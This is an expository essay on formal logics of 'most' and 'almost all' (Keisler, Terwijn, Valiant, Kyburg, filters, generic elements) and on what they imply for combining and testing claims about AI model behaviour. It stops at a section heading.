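Logicians have built this meaning of "most" into formal languages. In the 1970s, H. Jerome Keisler introduced a quantifier for it. The formula (Px ≥ r)φ(x) is true when the set of x that satisfy φ has measure at least r. *Almost Everywhere Elimination of Probability Quantifiers*, by Keisler and Lotfallah, gives the example "for at least 3/4 of all y". With r = 1 − ε, the quantifier expresses the definition of "most" above.

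Kuyper and Terwijn explain that Keisler left the ordinary "for all" and "there exists" out of his logic to avoid sets without a weight. In some infinite spaces, the set of pairs (x, y) with a property can have a weight while the set of every x that appears in such a pair has none. This problem doesn't arise for prompts, because they can be listed, and every set of items from a list can have a weight. Keisler posed the open problem of developing a version of his logic with the ordinary "for all".

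Terwijn's *Probabilistic Logic and Induction* (2005) instead keeps the language of first-order logic and changes the meaning of one symbol, the universal quantifier. "For all x, φ" now requires only that the x that satisfy φ have total weight at least 1 − ε. "There is an x with φ" still requires a single example. Negation moves inward by the usual rules, so "not for all x, φ" becomes "there is an x with not φ", and "there is no x with φ" becomes "for all x, not φ". Terwijn and Kuyper later offered this approach as a possible answer to Keisler's problem.

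At a tolerance of 10%, this gives the following results for the assistant that handles 93.3% of traffic:

| Sentence | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant handles all requests | handled requests weigh at least 90% | true |
| The assistant does not handle all requests | at least one request is unhandled | true |
| There is an unhandled request | at least one request is unhandled | true |
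| There is no unhandled request | handled requests weigh at least 90% | true |

The first two sentences are negations of each other and both are true, as are the last two. This happens whenever exceptions exist but their total weight is at most ε. In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every sentence. Terwijn's logic is *paraconsistent*, meaning that a sentence and its negation can both hold without this consequence. The assistant itself is not contradictory, because "all" allows a few failures and "not all" requires only one.

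Terwijn proves that a sentence and its negation can't both be false. For example, if the handled requests weigh less than 90%, at least one request is unhandled. In classical logic, exactly one of the two holds. In intuitionistic logic, a stricter system often explained in terms of proofs, at most one does.

"For all" and "there is" are treated differently because of what a sample can show. One unhandled request in a sample proves that such requests exist, but only checking every request can prove that there are none. Terwijn traces this concern to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who pointed out that outside formal settings a universal statement can be true only when every instance has been examined.

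Terwijn considered a more symmetrical definition, under which "there is an x with φ" would mean that the x that are φ together weigh more than ε. A sentence and its negation could then never both be true. But if the failures weighed almost exactly ε, no finite sample could reliably show whether they weighed more than ε. The overlap in the definition he adopted avoids this problem, because both answers are correct when the failures weigh a little less than ε. This lets him prove that random samples can settle any sentence of the logic with high confidence. *Computabilities of Validity and Satisfiability in Probability Logics over Finite and Countable Models* (Yang, 2018) studies both versions and treats the weighted "there is" as the dual of Terwijn's "for all".

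Keisler's treatment of negation is safer for published claims. "It is false that the model behaves well on most inputs" should mean that the failures have a total weight above ε, not just that someone found a failure.

Sentences with two weighted quantifiers also need care. Suppose that with 90% of system prompts, a model behaves well on exactly 90% of user messages, and with the other 10% it always behaves badly. At a tolerance of 10%, "for all system prompts, for all messages, it behaves well" is true. But if system prompts and messages are chosen independently, the model behaves well on only 81% of the combinations. Yang notes that applying the weighted "for all" to two variables in turn is not the same as weighing the pairs. The order of the quantifiers can also matter, as in the table of three system prompts and three messages at a tolerance of one third. Both problems disappear if each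 combination of system prompt and message counts as one input, with one measure over the combinations.

Weighted quantifiers also make reasoning harder. Yang reports that for a rational tolerance strictly between 0 and 1, no algorithm can decide in general whether a sentence of Terwijn's logic is true under every measure, and the problem is harder than it is for first-order logic. However, Yang shows that an algorithm can decide the question by solving systems of linear inequalities if the sentences use only properties of single inputs, such as "polite" or "correct". Simple claims about test results use only such properties.

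### Weight over inputs or over whole situations

Keisler and Terwijn put weights on the things inside a single situation. According to Kuyper and Terwijn, most work on probability and logic instead puts them on whole situations, which logicians call "models" (unrelated to language models). The computer scientist Leslie Valiant took this second approach in *Robust logics* (2000), which introduced *PAC semantics*. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the name of his earlier theory of what a program can learn from random examples.

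A rule that a program has learned may have exceptions, so Valiant described the reliability of such rules with a weaker notion than the usual validity, which requires a rule to hold in every possible situation. A sentence is *(1 − ε)-valid* if it is true in a randomly drawn situation with probability at least 1 − ε. *Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic* (Belle and Juba, 2019) extends this notion to sentences with quantifiers over infinitely many things. "For all" keeps its ordinary meaning within each situation.

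*Query-Driven Learning for Lifted Reasoning* (Ge and Juba, 2026) illustrates the definition with "all squirrels are grey". The sentence is 0.9-valid if at least 90% of situations contain no squirrel of another color. Suppose there are many forests, each with 99 grey squirrels and one red squirrel. Then the sentence is true in Terwijn's sense in every forest at a tolerance of 1%, because 99% of the squirrels there are grey. But no forest has only grey squirrels, so in Valiant's sense the sentence is true with probability zero.

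The same gap appears when an AI agent carries out tasks of 100 steps and gets 99% of all steps right. If each run contains exactly one bad step, no run is error-free. If errors occur independently at each step, about 37% of runs are error-free. If all the errors fall in one run out of every 100, 99% of runs are error-free. "The agent behaves well in most cases" could be true or false depending on whether a case is a step or a run. Someone who relies on the finished work will usually care about runs, and can treat the whole run as one input. The definition of "most" stays the same, but the weight is now on runs instead of steps.

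Ge and Juba study situations that an observer sees only in part. They show that if violations of a rule are always hidden, the data can be exactly the same whether the rule always holds or often fails. They therefore assume that whenever a rule fails in a situation, the observer sees a violation with probability at least η. If the rule fails in more than a share ε of situations, violations are then visible in at least a share ηε.

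For example, suppose a reviewer reads a random tenth of the messages in each conversation and recognizes every bad message she reads. She then has at least a 10% chance of seeing a bad message in any conversation that contains one. If she finds bad messages in 0.5% of the conversations she reviews, at most about 5% of conversations contain one, ignoring sampling error. The calculation fails if the messages she doesn't see aren't a random selection. If the log omits the agent's file operations and all the agent's mistakes occur there, she will find nothing wrong, however many conversations she reads.

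## Combining several "most" claims

Suppose a developer reports that most inputs get a harmless answer and that most inputs get a helpful answer. Under some meanings of "most", but not all, it follows that most inputs get an answer that is both harmless and helpful.

Suppose most inputs get a harmless answer and most get a helpful one. If a filter defines "most", then most inputs get an answer that is both, because the intersection of two large sets is large. A weak filter requires just that two large sets overlap, so it guarantees only that at least one input gets such an answer. With three properties, even that can fail. In the earlier example, where any two of the three request types form a large set, each property could fail on a different type, so no type would have all three. Under a measure, the conclusion that most inputs have all the properties holds with a larger tolerance, which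 we can calculate.

### How tolerances add up

In *Probabilistic Acceptance*, Kyburg (2013) proves that if each of k properties holds on inputs with total weight at least 1 − ε, then all k hold together on inputs with total weight at least 1 − kε. Each property fails on inputs with total weight at most ε, so the inputs that fail at least one property have total weight at most kε. The proof doesn't assume that the failures are independent.

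Suppose each property holds on exactly 95% of inputs:

| Number of properties | Guaranteed joint share | Joint share if failures are independent | Joint share if the same inputs fail every property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90.3% | 95% |
| 5 | 75% | 77.4% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 59.9% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 35.8% | 95% |

*Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* (Juba, 2012) shows that nobody can improve the guarantee without knowing more about the distribution, if an input can fail any one property and still meet the others. For ten properties, the worst case has ten inputs with probability 5% each, which each fail a different property, and one input with probability 50% that meets all ten. Each property then holds with probability 95%, but all ten hold together with probability only 50%.

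Harmlessness and helpfulness may come close to this worst case. Refusing an innocent question is harmless but unhelpful, while explaining how to make a weapon may be helpful but harmful. If few answers fail on both counts, the combined tolerance is almost the sum of the two. Other failures tend to occur together. For example, a model that misunderstands Swahili will probably give answers in Swahili that are both incorrect and unhelpful.

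### The lottery paradox

When the tolerance is large enough, a set of "most" claims can be true even though no input meets all of them. Terwijn gives an example with three statements, which we can apply to a model's replies:

- All replies answer the question.
- All replies refuse to answer.
- All replies do exactly one of these two things.

No reply can satisfy all three statements, but in Terwijn's logic all three can be true at a tolerance of one third. Suppose three types of request are equally common. The model says that it can't help and then answers anyway on the first type, simply answers on the second, and simply refuses on the third. Each statement then has one type as its exception. The three statements can't all be true at a smaller tolerance, because every reply is an exception to at least one of them. The weights of the three sets of exceptions therefore add up to at least 1,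 so at least one set has a weight of a third or more.

A smaller tolerance only increases the number of statements needed to produce the contradiction. Kyburg showed this with his *lottery paradox*, published in 1961. At a tolerance of ε, consider a fair lottery with one winner and 1/ε tickets, rounded up, which is 20 tickets when the tolerance is 5%. Each ticket has a 95% probability of losing, so we may accept that it will lose. If we may also combine the statements we accept, we have to accept that every ticket will lose, although we know that one will win.

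The same thing happens with requests. Suppose requests fall into 20 equally common types. Most requests are not of type 1, most are not of type 2, and so on up to type 20, but every request belongs to one of the types.

Some philosophers have tried to keep the rule of conjunction by restricting which probable statements we may accept. Keith Lehrer proposed accepting a statement only if it is more probable than any statement that conflicts with it. Kyburg objects with a lottery in which each ticket has a slightly better chance of winning than the one before. We can accept that the first ticket will lose, then that the second will, and so on, until we conclude that the last ticket will win, although its chance may be tiny. Another proposal is to accept probable statements one at a time as long as they don't contradict those already accepted. The statements we accept then depend on the order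 in which we consider them. Under this rule, the claims readers may believe about a model would depend on the order of the tests in the report.

Kyburg preferred to give up unrestricted conjunction. According to Makinson's *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes* (2012), Kyburg jokingly called insistence on it "conjunctivitis".

Makinson had found a similar problem in 1964 while reading a mathematics textbook. Its author believed every statement in the book but wrote in the preface that some errors surely remained. Those beliefs can't all be true, yet Makinson thinks the author was rational to hold them. Similarly, a developer can have good grounds for each of 100 claims about a model and still expect a few to be wrong.

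### Which inferences survive a threshold

Conjunction is one of several ways to draw a conclusion from "most" claims. In *The quantitative/qualitative watershed for rules of uncertain inference*, Hawthorne and Makinson (2007) studied which rules of inference are safe when "most A are B" means that the share of A that are B reaches a fixed threshold. A rule is safe if its conclusion reaches the threshold whenever all its premises do. In the table, "most" in a premise means "at least 80%".

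| Premises | Conclusion | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|
| Most requests get a correct and polite answer | Most requests get a correct answer | 80% |
| Most requests get a correct and polite answer | Most correct answers are polite | 80% |
| Most requests get a correct answer; all get a polite one | Most requests get an answer that is both | 80% |
| Most requests in each of two separate groups succeed | Most requests in the combined group succeed | 80% |
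| Most requests in each of two overlapping groups succeed | Most requests in the combined group succeed | 66.7% |
| Most requests get a correct answer; most get a polite one | Most requests get an answer that is both | 60% |
| Most requests get a correct answer; most get a polite one | Most correct answers are polite | 75% |
| Most requests get an answer; most answers are correct | Most requests get a correct answer | 64% |

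When two groups of requests overlap, a model can score higher on each group than on the two combined. Suppose a tester has 12 requests. Eight are medical requests in Swahili, and the model succeeds on all of them. Two are medical requests in other languages and two are non-medical requests in Swahili, and the model fails on all four. It succeeds on 8 of 10 medical requests and 8 of 10 Swahili requests, but only 8 of 12 overall. Both group scores include all eight successes, but each includes only two of the four failures.

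The last row matters for tests that report accuracy only on the questions a model chose to answer. A model that answers 80% of questions and gets 80% of those right may answer only 64% of all questions correctly.

James Hawthorne proposed a list of six safe rules in 1996. He and Makinson conjectured that every safe rule with finitely many premises follows from those six, but Paris and Simmonds proved in 2009 that infinitely many more are needed. One of the simplest additional rules is that if most requests succeed in each pair of three separate groups combined, most succeed in all three combined.

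### Conjunction as a rule that loses strength

Makinson doesn't want to abandon conjunction. He proposes to keep it as a *lossy* rule, by analogy with compressing an image, where each step may lose some quality but the loss has a known limit. For two properties, the exact loss is:

weight failing the combination = weight failing A + weight failing B − weight failing both.

One can therefore use the rule a few times if each separate claim holds on well over the required share of inputs. For example, if ten properties each hold on 99.5% of inputs, all ten hold simultaneously on at least 95%.

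Narrowing a claim to a smaller group has no such limit. A model that succeeds on 99% of requests may still fail on every request from a group that makes up 1% of traffic. Johnson and Parikh argued that this is rare. In Makinson's illustration of their idea, a success rate above 95% stays at 94% or more in about 99% of all possible subgroups. Makinson replies that people don't choose subgroups at random. Someone attacking a model can pick the worst one, like the opponent in a debate whom Makinson describes.

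Ernest Adams found another way to defend conjunction. Bamber and Goodman (2001), in *Reasoning with Assertions of High Conditional Probability*, explain that in his logic a rule is valid if we can bring the conclusion as close to certainty as we like by bringing the premises close enough to certainty. Conjunction meets this condition because k properties hold together at a tolerance of 5% if each holds at a tolerance of 5%/k. Makinson objects that accepting the rule without limits brings back the lottery paradox. The rule is difficult to apply to test results because the developer has to know the number of properties before setting the tolerance for each.

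### When a measure behaves like a filter

Some measures do allow unlimited conjunction, even with a tolerance above zero. Suppose the set of inputs is finite, and call a set large if it weighs at least 1 − ε. The large sets form a filter exactly when there is a set C such that:

- C weighs at least 1 − ε, and
- each input in C weighs more than ε.

To see why, suppose such a set C exists. Any set that lacks a member of C weighs less than 1 − ε, so it isn't large. The large sets are therefore exactly the sets that contain C, and these form a filter with C as its core.

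Suppose instead that the large sets form a filter. Every filter on a finite set has a core, and the core is itself large, so it weighs at least 1 − ε. Each input in the core must weigh more than ε. Otherwise, the set of all other inputs would weigh at least 1 − ε and would therefore be large, but every large set contains the core.

In *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) prove an equivalent result about a person who believes every statement whose probability reaches a threshold. They illustrate it with four possibilities, with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 5% and 5%. We can think of these as the options in a telephone menu.

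| Tolerance | Do the large sets form a filter? | Core |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | yes | all four options |
| 5% to just under 10% | no | none |
| 10% to just under 30% | yes | the 60% and 30% options |
| 30% to just under 40% | no | none |
| 40% to just under 50% | yes | the 60% option |

A stricter tolerance doesn't always make "most" claims safer to combine. At a 10% tolerance, "most calls succeed" means that the two most common options work, so any number of "most" claims can be combined. At 5%, two properties could each fail on a different rare option. Each property would hold for 95% of calls, but both would hold together for only 90%.

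Prompts are much more varied than menu options. Each input in the core weighs more than ε, so the core must have fewer than 1/ε members. At a tolerance of 5%, it has at most 19 inputs, which must make up at least 95% of everything users send. No realistic distribution over prompts is this concentrated. At 1%, the core can have up to 99 inputs, but they must make up at least 99% of the total.

Grouping prompts into types doesn't help much. In the example with 1,000 request types, the traffic weights give a filter only when the tolerance is below about 0.011%, the weight of a rare type. The core then contains all 1,000 types, so "most" means "all".

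Conversely, a theorem by Fernando implies that every filter on a finite set can be produced by some measure and threshold. For the filter whose core is the 100 common types, we can give each of those types a weight of 1%, give the rare types no weight, and set the tolerance below 1%. A set then counts as large exactly when it contains every common type. But these weights don't match the traffic, where 10% of requests belong to rare types.

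### Weight 1 and big-stepped probabilities

Properties that hold with weight 1 can be combined more freely than the definition of a filter requires. The union of an infinite list of sets of measure zero still has measure zero (Tel Aviv University lecture notes, 2013), so if each property in an infinite list holds with weight 1, they all hold together with weight 1. For points chosen uniformly between 0 and 1, the filter of sets with weight 1 is free, because each single point has weight zero.

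A stronger requirement is that conjunction should work inside every subset of the inputs as well as overall. *Comparative uncertainty, belief functions and accepted beliefs* (Dubois, Fargier and Prade, 2013) shows that, for "more likely than not", every subset with positive weight must then have its own core, and that only very special probability measures meet the requirement.

*Big-stepped probabilities* meet the requirement. Under such a measure, no two inputs have the same weight, and each input weighs more than all the lighter ones together, as with weights of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. The heaviest input in any subset therefore outweighs the others combined, so a property holds on more than half of the subset's weight exactly when it holds on that one input. *Possibilistic and Standard Probabilistic Semantics of Conditional Knowledge Bases* (Benferhat, Dubois and Prade, 1999) uses these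 measures to interpret System P, a standard set of rules, including conjunction, for reasoning about what is normally true. Earlier interpretations of System P had relied on infinitesimal probabilities.

Traffic is never distributed this way. With 1,000 types of request, the most common type would have to be more than 10^300 times as frequent as the rarest. The most common type would also make up more than half of all requests, so "most requests succeed" would mean only that this type succeeds.

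### When the two meanings contradict each other

On an infinite set, two natural filters can give opposite answers. *Absolute versus probabilistic classification in a logical setting* (Jain, Martin and Stephan, 2006) distinguishes two main readings of "almost all" for a continuum of possibilities. One comes from measure theory and requires weight 1, and the other comes from topology and uses *Baire category*.

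In topology, a set of real numbers is *nowhere dense* if every interval contains a smaller interval that contains none of its points. A set is *meager*, or of first category, if it is the union of a finite or infinite list of nowhere dense sets. Meager sets count as negligible, and their complements form a filter. *A decomposition theorem* (Sander, 1981) generalizes a well-known theorem that the real numbers split into a meager set and a set of measure zero. Almost all real numbers are therefore in the meager set by measure, but outside it by category.

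An example adapted from a proof by Jain and his coauthors shows how this can happen. We say that a number between 0 and 1 has a long run at position n if its binary digits from n + 1 to 2n are all 1. If we choose the digits by tossing a coin, the chance of a long run at position n is 1/2^n. The chance of at least one long run at or after position 11 is therefore less than 0.1%, and it approaches zero as the starting position increases. So the numbers with only finitely many long runs have a total weight of 1.

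The numbers with only finitely many long runs still form a meager set. Each of them has no long run from some position N onwards, so it is enough to show that, for any given N, the numbers with this property are nowhere dense. Every interval contains a smaller one in which all numbers share the same first n digits, for some n of at least N. If we also fix the next n digits as 1, we get a still smaller interval where every number has a long run at position n, so it contains no number without long runs from N onwards.

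A filter and a measure can give contradictory results even when the number of possible inputs is finite, as it is for real models. For example, a filter's core could be the single request type "my card has been stolen". An assistant that gives helpful answers only to these reports would help with "most inputs" under this filter, but would fail to help with 99.1% of requests by traffic.

Combining claims that use "most" in different senses is therefore risky. If the same assistant gives harmful answers to reports of stolen cards and harmless answers to everything else, then "most inputs get a harmless answer" is true by traffic. "Most inputs get a helpful answer" is true under the filter, but no input gets an answer that is both harmless and helpful.

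### Counting joint passes

Even when every claim uses the same measure, the share of inputs that satisfy all the claims can vary widely for the same separate pass rates. Suppose testers grade 200 answers and find that 190 are harmless and 190 are helpful. Between 180 and 190 answers are then both. With ten properties that each pass 190 times, anywhere from 100 to 190 answers could pass all ten. The average of the ten pass rates is 95% in every case, so it doesn't narrow the range. Testers who graded every answer on all ten properties can count how many passed all ten.

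If the testers used different prompts for different properties, they can't count how many prompts passed on every property. Developers often test harmlessness on requests that break their usage policies and helpfulness on ordinary requests. Anthropic's figure for Claude Opus 4.1 comes from a harmlessness test of this kind. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on such a test and fail a helpfulness test completely. Adding up the tolerances doesn't help either, because the two rates describe different sets of inputs.

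To support a joint claim, testers should use prompts that represent the inputs the claim is about, grade each answer on every property the claim mentions, and report how many answers passed on all the properties. Without that count, separate pass rates from the same prompts support only a weaker joint claim, whose tolerance is the sum of the separate tolerances.

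## What finite testing shows when "most" is a filter

When a filter defines "most", a finite test can sometimes settle a claim about most inputs if the filter has a core. If the filter is free, meaning it has no core, a finite test can never settle the claim without an assumption about how the model behaves on untested inputs.

### Free filters

In a free filter, no input belongs to every large set, so for any input x, some large set lacks x. The set of all inputs except x contains that large set, so it is large too. The intersection of finitely many large sets is also large, so we can remove any finite number of inputs from the whole and still have a large set.

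Let A be the set of inputs that pass, and let B be the set of inputs that pass after the outcomes change on a finite set E. If A is large, then the part of A outside E is also large, because it is the intersection of two large sets. B contains that part, so B is large. The same argument works with A and B swapped, so A is large exactly when B is. Changing the outcome on finitely many inputs therefore never changes whether "most inputs pass" is true.

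Suppose a tester runs a million prompts and all of them pass. The claim is true if every other prompt also passes, and false if every other prompt fails. In the second case, the failing prompts form a large set because they include all prompts except that million, and the passing prompts can't also form one because a filter can't contain two sets with nothing in common. The test results are the same in both cases, so they don't show whether the claim is true. They wouldn't show it if all million prompts had failed, either. Choosing each prompt in light of the earlier results doesn't help, since the tester still has to stop at some point.

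Random sampling doesn't help either if the inputs can be put on a list, as prompts can. Any probability distribution over a list puts at least 99.9999% of its weight on some finite part of the list, so a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 99.9% chance of falling entirely within that part. If a model failed on every prompt there and passed on all the others, the tester would almost certainly see 1,000 failures, although "most prompts pass" would be true.

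Sampling can be informative when the filter comes from a measure. For points between 0 and 1, the sets of weight 1 form a free filter. If most points have a property in this sense, a point drawn uniformly at random has it with probability 1, so a single failure is very strong evidence against the claim. Passes are much weaker evidence, because a property can fail to hold for "most" points and still pass many tests. If the points that have it form a set of weight 99.99%, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 random points will all have it.

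Suppose "most" means "all but finitely many", and a tester checks the natural numbers in order. After each pass she answers "yes" to whether the claim is true, and after each failure she answers "no". If the claim is true, all her answers after the last failure are correct. But however long she tests, she never knows whether she has already seen the last failure.

Veloso reaches a similar conclusion through logic. He proves that premises without "most" imply "most x are φ" only if they imply "all x are φ". Test results are premises without "most", so the theorem applies to them. Veloso takes the theorem to support the view that "almost all" needs positive information, since otherwise it reduces to "all".

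### Testing the core

Real models accept only finitely many inputs, so any filter on those inputs has a core. "Most inputs pass" then means "every core input passes". A single failure refutes the claim if it is in the core and has no effect otherwise.

A failure in the core makes the claim false however the tester found it, even if she spent a week looking for the one report of a stolen card that confuses a bank's assistant. Under a measure, she would also need to know how much weight such reports carry.

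Passing results prove the claim only if the tester has tried every core input. For example, if the core is the 100 common request types and she has tested 99 of them, all of which passed, the claim still depends on whether the last one passes.

A random sample of the core has the same limitation. If one of the 100 common types fails, a tester who tries 50 different types at random has a 50% chance of missing it. She has to try 95 to reduce that chance to 5%. If the core contains a million prompts and one of them fails, a random sample of 1,000 will miss it 99.9% of the time. Those 1,000 passes support a weighted claim, such as "at least 99.7% of the core passes", which differs from "most inputs pass" under the filter.

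Software teams often keep a suite of tests that every new version must pass before release. The suite works like a core, because one failure blocks the release no matter how well the version does on other tests. If the suite is the whole core, passing it establishes the claim, but the claim then covers nothing outside the suite. The core may also be wider than the suite. For example, a bank might test ten ways of reporting a stolen card but care about every way a customer might report one. Passing the suite is then necessary for the claim but not sufficient.

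A developer who edits the suite can also change what "most" means. If the model fails on one prompt and the developer removes that prompt, more sets count as large, and "most inputs pass" may become true although the model is no better. Adding a prompt makes the claim harder to satisfy. The developer should therefore finalize the suite before seeing the results and publish any later changes.

Some teams allow a few failures, for example two in 100 prompts. This rule doesn't define a filter, because the failures allowed for separate properties can add up to more than the limit.

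Must-pass suites are also sensitive to randomness in the model's responses. Suppose a prompt passes if the model answers it correctly more often than not, and the model answers each of 100 core prompts correctly 99% of the time. Every core prompt therefore passes, and the claim is true. But if the tester runs each prompt once, and the runs are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one answer will be wrong. If she runs each prompt three times and goes by the majority, the chance that any prompt wrongly fails drops to about 3%.

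On an infinite set, a filter can also fall between the two cases. Suppose a set of natural numbers is large if it contains 0 and all but finitely many of the other numbers. A failure on 0 refutes "most numbers pass", but no finite number of passes can establish it, because the filter has no core.

### Defining "most" through designated sets

An evaluator may prefer to name several sets of inputs instead of one core, with the rule that a property holds for "most" inputs if it holds throughout at least one of them:

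"most x are φ" is true if and only if B ⊆ {x : φ(x)} for at least one designated set B.

Under this rule, any set that contains a large set is also large. There must be at least one designated set, because otherwise not even the set of all inputs would be large. The empty set cannot be designated, because then every set would be large. Whether the rule gives a filter, a weak filter or neither depends on how the designated sets overlap.

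**The rule gives a filter exactly when the overlap of any two designated sets contains a designated set.** Suppose this condition holds and A and A′ are large. Then A contains a designated set B, and A′ contains a designated set B′. The overlap of B and B′ contains a designated set, which also lies in the overlap of A and A′, so that overlap is large. Conversely, suppose the rule gives a filter. Designated sets are large, so the overlap of any two is large and therefore contains a designated set.

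The rule gives a weak filter exactly when any two designated sets overlap. If they do, any two large sets also overlap, because each contains a designated set. Conversely, if the rule gives a weak filter, any two large sets overlap, and so do any two designated sets, because designated sets are large.

Without either condition on overlaps, the rule gives the families that Carnielli and Grácio use for "many". They call these "families of principal filters". The name fits because, for each designated set, the sets that contain it form a filter with that set as its core. A company that approves a model if it passes either of two suites with no prompt in common uses "many" in this sense. If the model gives long answers throughout one suite and short answers throughout the other, the rule supports both "many inputs get long answers" and "many inputs get short answers".

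In the earlier example of three request types, a set is large if it contains at least two of them. The large sets, which include {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3}, form only a weak filter.

| Two designated sets | Their overlap | Does the overlap contain a designated set? |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2} and {2,3} | {2} | no |
| {1,2} and {1,3} | {1} | no |
| {2,3} and {1,3} | {3} | no |

Because no overlap contains a designated set, two properties can each hold for most types without holding together for most types.

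Two passes are enough to establish a "most" claim here, without testing the third type. But one failure doesn't refute the claim, because one designated set always excludes the type that failed. In general, a tester can refute a claim under this rule only by finding a failure in every designated set. A single failing input is enough if it belongs to all of them.

The numbers 1, 2 and 3 could also stand for three graders who judge one answer by majority vote. Graders 1 and 2 find the answer correct, and graders 2 and 3 find it polite. A majority therefore finds it correct and a majority finds it polite, but only grader 2 finds it both. This is an example of the *discursive dilemma* in voting theory, which Carnielli and Grácio connect with their logic of majorities.

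We can turn the example into a filter by replacing {1,3} with {2}. The designated sets are then {1,2}, {2,3} and {2}, and the overlap of any two is {2}. But {1,2} and {2,3} are now redundant, since any set that contains either of them also contains {2}.

The same happens whenever finitely many designated sets give a filter. The overlap of any two of them contains a designated set. The overlap of that set with the next one on the list also contains one, and repeating this step to the end of the list gives a designated set that lies inside all the others. This set is the core. An evaluator who starts with several alternative suites and wants to combine "most" claims freely therefore ends up with a single must-pass suite.

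An infinite family of designated sets can avoid this. For example, the family could contain, for each natural number n, the set of all natural numbers from n upwards. The overlap of any two of these sets is the smaller one, so they give a filter. It is the "all but finitely many" filter, which is free.

### When a test set represents a filter

So far, the property could be any set of inputs. But a tester may know something about where a model can fail. Let D be a class of properties, each treated as the set of inputs that meet it. If the tester doesn't know which inputs the model passes, D contains every set of passing inputs she considers possible.

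A set of inputs R *represents* a filter F for the class D if, for every set A in D:

A ∈ F if and only if R ⊆ A.

In other words, most inputs have the property exactly when every input in R has it. This condition has two parts:

- R lies inside every large set in D. Otherwise, some true "most" claim would fail the test.
- For every set in D that isn't large, R contains an input outside it. Otherwise, some false "most" claim would pass the test.

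Let L be the set of inputs that belong to every large set in D. Any R that represents the filter must lie inside L, so if R contains an input outside some set, L does too. If any R works, then, L also works. A suitable R therefore exists exactly when every set in D that contains all of L is large.

When D is finite, L always works because it is an intersection of finitely many large sets and is therefore large itself. Any other set in D that contains L is also large.

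Finitely many test inputs are also enough when D is finite, even if L is infinite. For each set in D that isn't large, we can choose one input that is in L but not in that set. Every large set in D contains L, so it contains all the chosen inputs, and every set in D that isn't large leaves out at least one of them. The chosen inputs therefore represent the filter, and there are at most as many of them as sets in D that aren't large.

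This holds even for free filters. Suppose prompts can have any length, "most" means "all but finitely many", and a tester already knows that a model handles either exactly the prompts longer than 1,000 words or exactly those with an even number of words. In the first case, the model handles most prompts, because only finitely many have 1,000 words or fewer. In the second, it doesn't, because infinitely many prompts have an odd number of words. Testing one prompt of 1,001 words distinguishes the two cases, because the model handles it only in the first. The tester's prior knowledge connects the prompt she tried to the ones she didn't, and the impossibility result shows that this connection is missing without such knowledge.

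A more natural assumption is that inputs of the same kind pass or fail together. Sorting requests by 10 languages and 20 topics, for example, gives 200 kinds. There are then 2^200 possible sets of passing inputs, but L consists of whole kinds, so a tester can represent the filter with one request from each kind in L, which is at most 200 tests.

This assumption is doubtful for language models. In Larsen's tests, repeated runs of the same prompt sometimes gave different results, so two prompts of the same kind can give different results too. The assumption may be reasonable for a property that a fixed program controls, such as whether every reply in a given language ends with the same legal notice.

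With a weak filter, a suitable R may not exist, even when D is finite. In the example with three request types, let D contain {1,2}, {2,3}, {1,3} and {1}. No type belongs to all three pairs, so R would have to be empty. But an empty test has no failures, so it would support "most types pass" even when only type 1 passes.

Now let D contain every property. If the filter has a core C, then R must be exactly C. R can't contain anything outside C, because C is large. R must also contain every member c of C, because the set of all inputs except c isn't large, so R must include an input outside that set, and c is the only one.

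If the filter is free, no R works, not even an infinite one. Suppose R contains an input r. The set of all inputs except r is large, but R doesn't lie inside it. If R is empty, it lies inside the empty set, which isn't large. The proof only needs D to contain the empty set and the sets that leave out a single input. A tester who can rule out neither a model that fails on exactly one unknown prompt nor a model that fails on every prompt therefore has no representative test set under a free filter.

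### Typical and generic elements

Logicians arrived at a similar idea by asking what makes something a typical example. If birds generally fly and Tweety is a typical bird, we want to conclude that Tweety flies. Veloso proposes that a *typical* bird has the properties that almost all birds have, while a *generic* bird has exactly those properties. He notes that if a typical bird needed only the properties that all birds share, we couldn't conclude that Tweety flies, because some birds don't.

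Veloso calls a typical element a "local test" for a claim about "most", and the test is decisive if the element is generic. If a typical input fails, "most inputs pass" is false. If the input is generic, a pass also shows that the claim is true. A generic element for a class of properties is therefore a representative set with a single member.

Veloso works with ultrafilters, where one suitable input is enough to determine which properties in a finite class most inputs have. For each property, either the set of inputs that have it or the set that lack it is large. The intersection of these finitely many large sets is also large, so it isn't empty. Any input in it has exactly those properties in the class that most inputs have.

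With an ordinary filter, R may need more than one input. Suppose "most" means "all but finitely many", and D contains the set of even numbers and the set of odd numbers. Neither set is large, so R needs an odd number and an even number, such as 3 and 2, to have an input outside each. Under an ultrafilter, one of the two sets is large, and a single number from that set is enough.

When there are infinitely many properties, there may be no element that is generic for all of them. Veloso's example is the natural numbers with a free ultrafilter, in a language with a name for each number. Most numbers are different from 2, but 2 is not different from itself, so 2 isn't generic. The same argument rules out every other natural number. A generic element could only exist in a larger structure that also contains *non-standard* numbers, which lie beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on.

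Veloso's solution is to add a name for a generic element without requiring that anyone can find one. He introduces a new constant c and, for every property φ, the axiom

∇v φ(v) ↔ φ(c),

where ∇ is his quantifier for "almost all". He proves that these axioms add no new conclusions that don't mention c. This is possible even when no generic element exists, because a proof uses only finitely many axioms, and for finitely many properties there is always an actual element that can play the part of c.

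For example, from "most swans are white" we can conclude that the generic swan is white. If someone then finds a black swan, we can keep that conclusion and infer only that the black swan isn't generic. The generic swan is therefore useless as a test case, because no observation of an actual swan can count against the conclusion unless we know that swan is generic. A tester who dismisses each failure because the prompt "wasn't typical" makes her claim just as hard to refute. To avoid this, she needs to say which prompts are typical before she runs them.

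Claims with two quantifiers need two generic elements, and the order in which we choose them matters. From "generally, humans like dogs", Veloso derives that a generic human likes a generic dog. He introduces the generic human first, then a dog that is generic in a language that already has a name for that human.

The same procedure works for the earlier model that behaves well exactly when the user's message is at least as long as the system prompt. If we choose the system prompt first, a message that is typical relative to it will be longer, so the model behaves well. Choosing the message first reverses the result, because a typical system prompt will then be longer than the message. A tester who wants to check "under most system prompts, the model behaves well on most messages" should therefore choose the system prompts before the messages.

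### Replacing "most" with "all"

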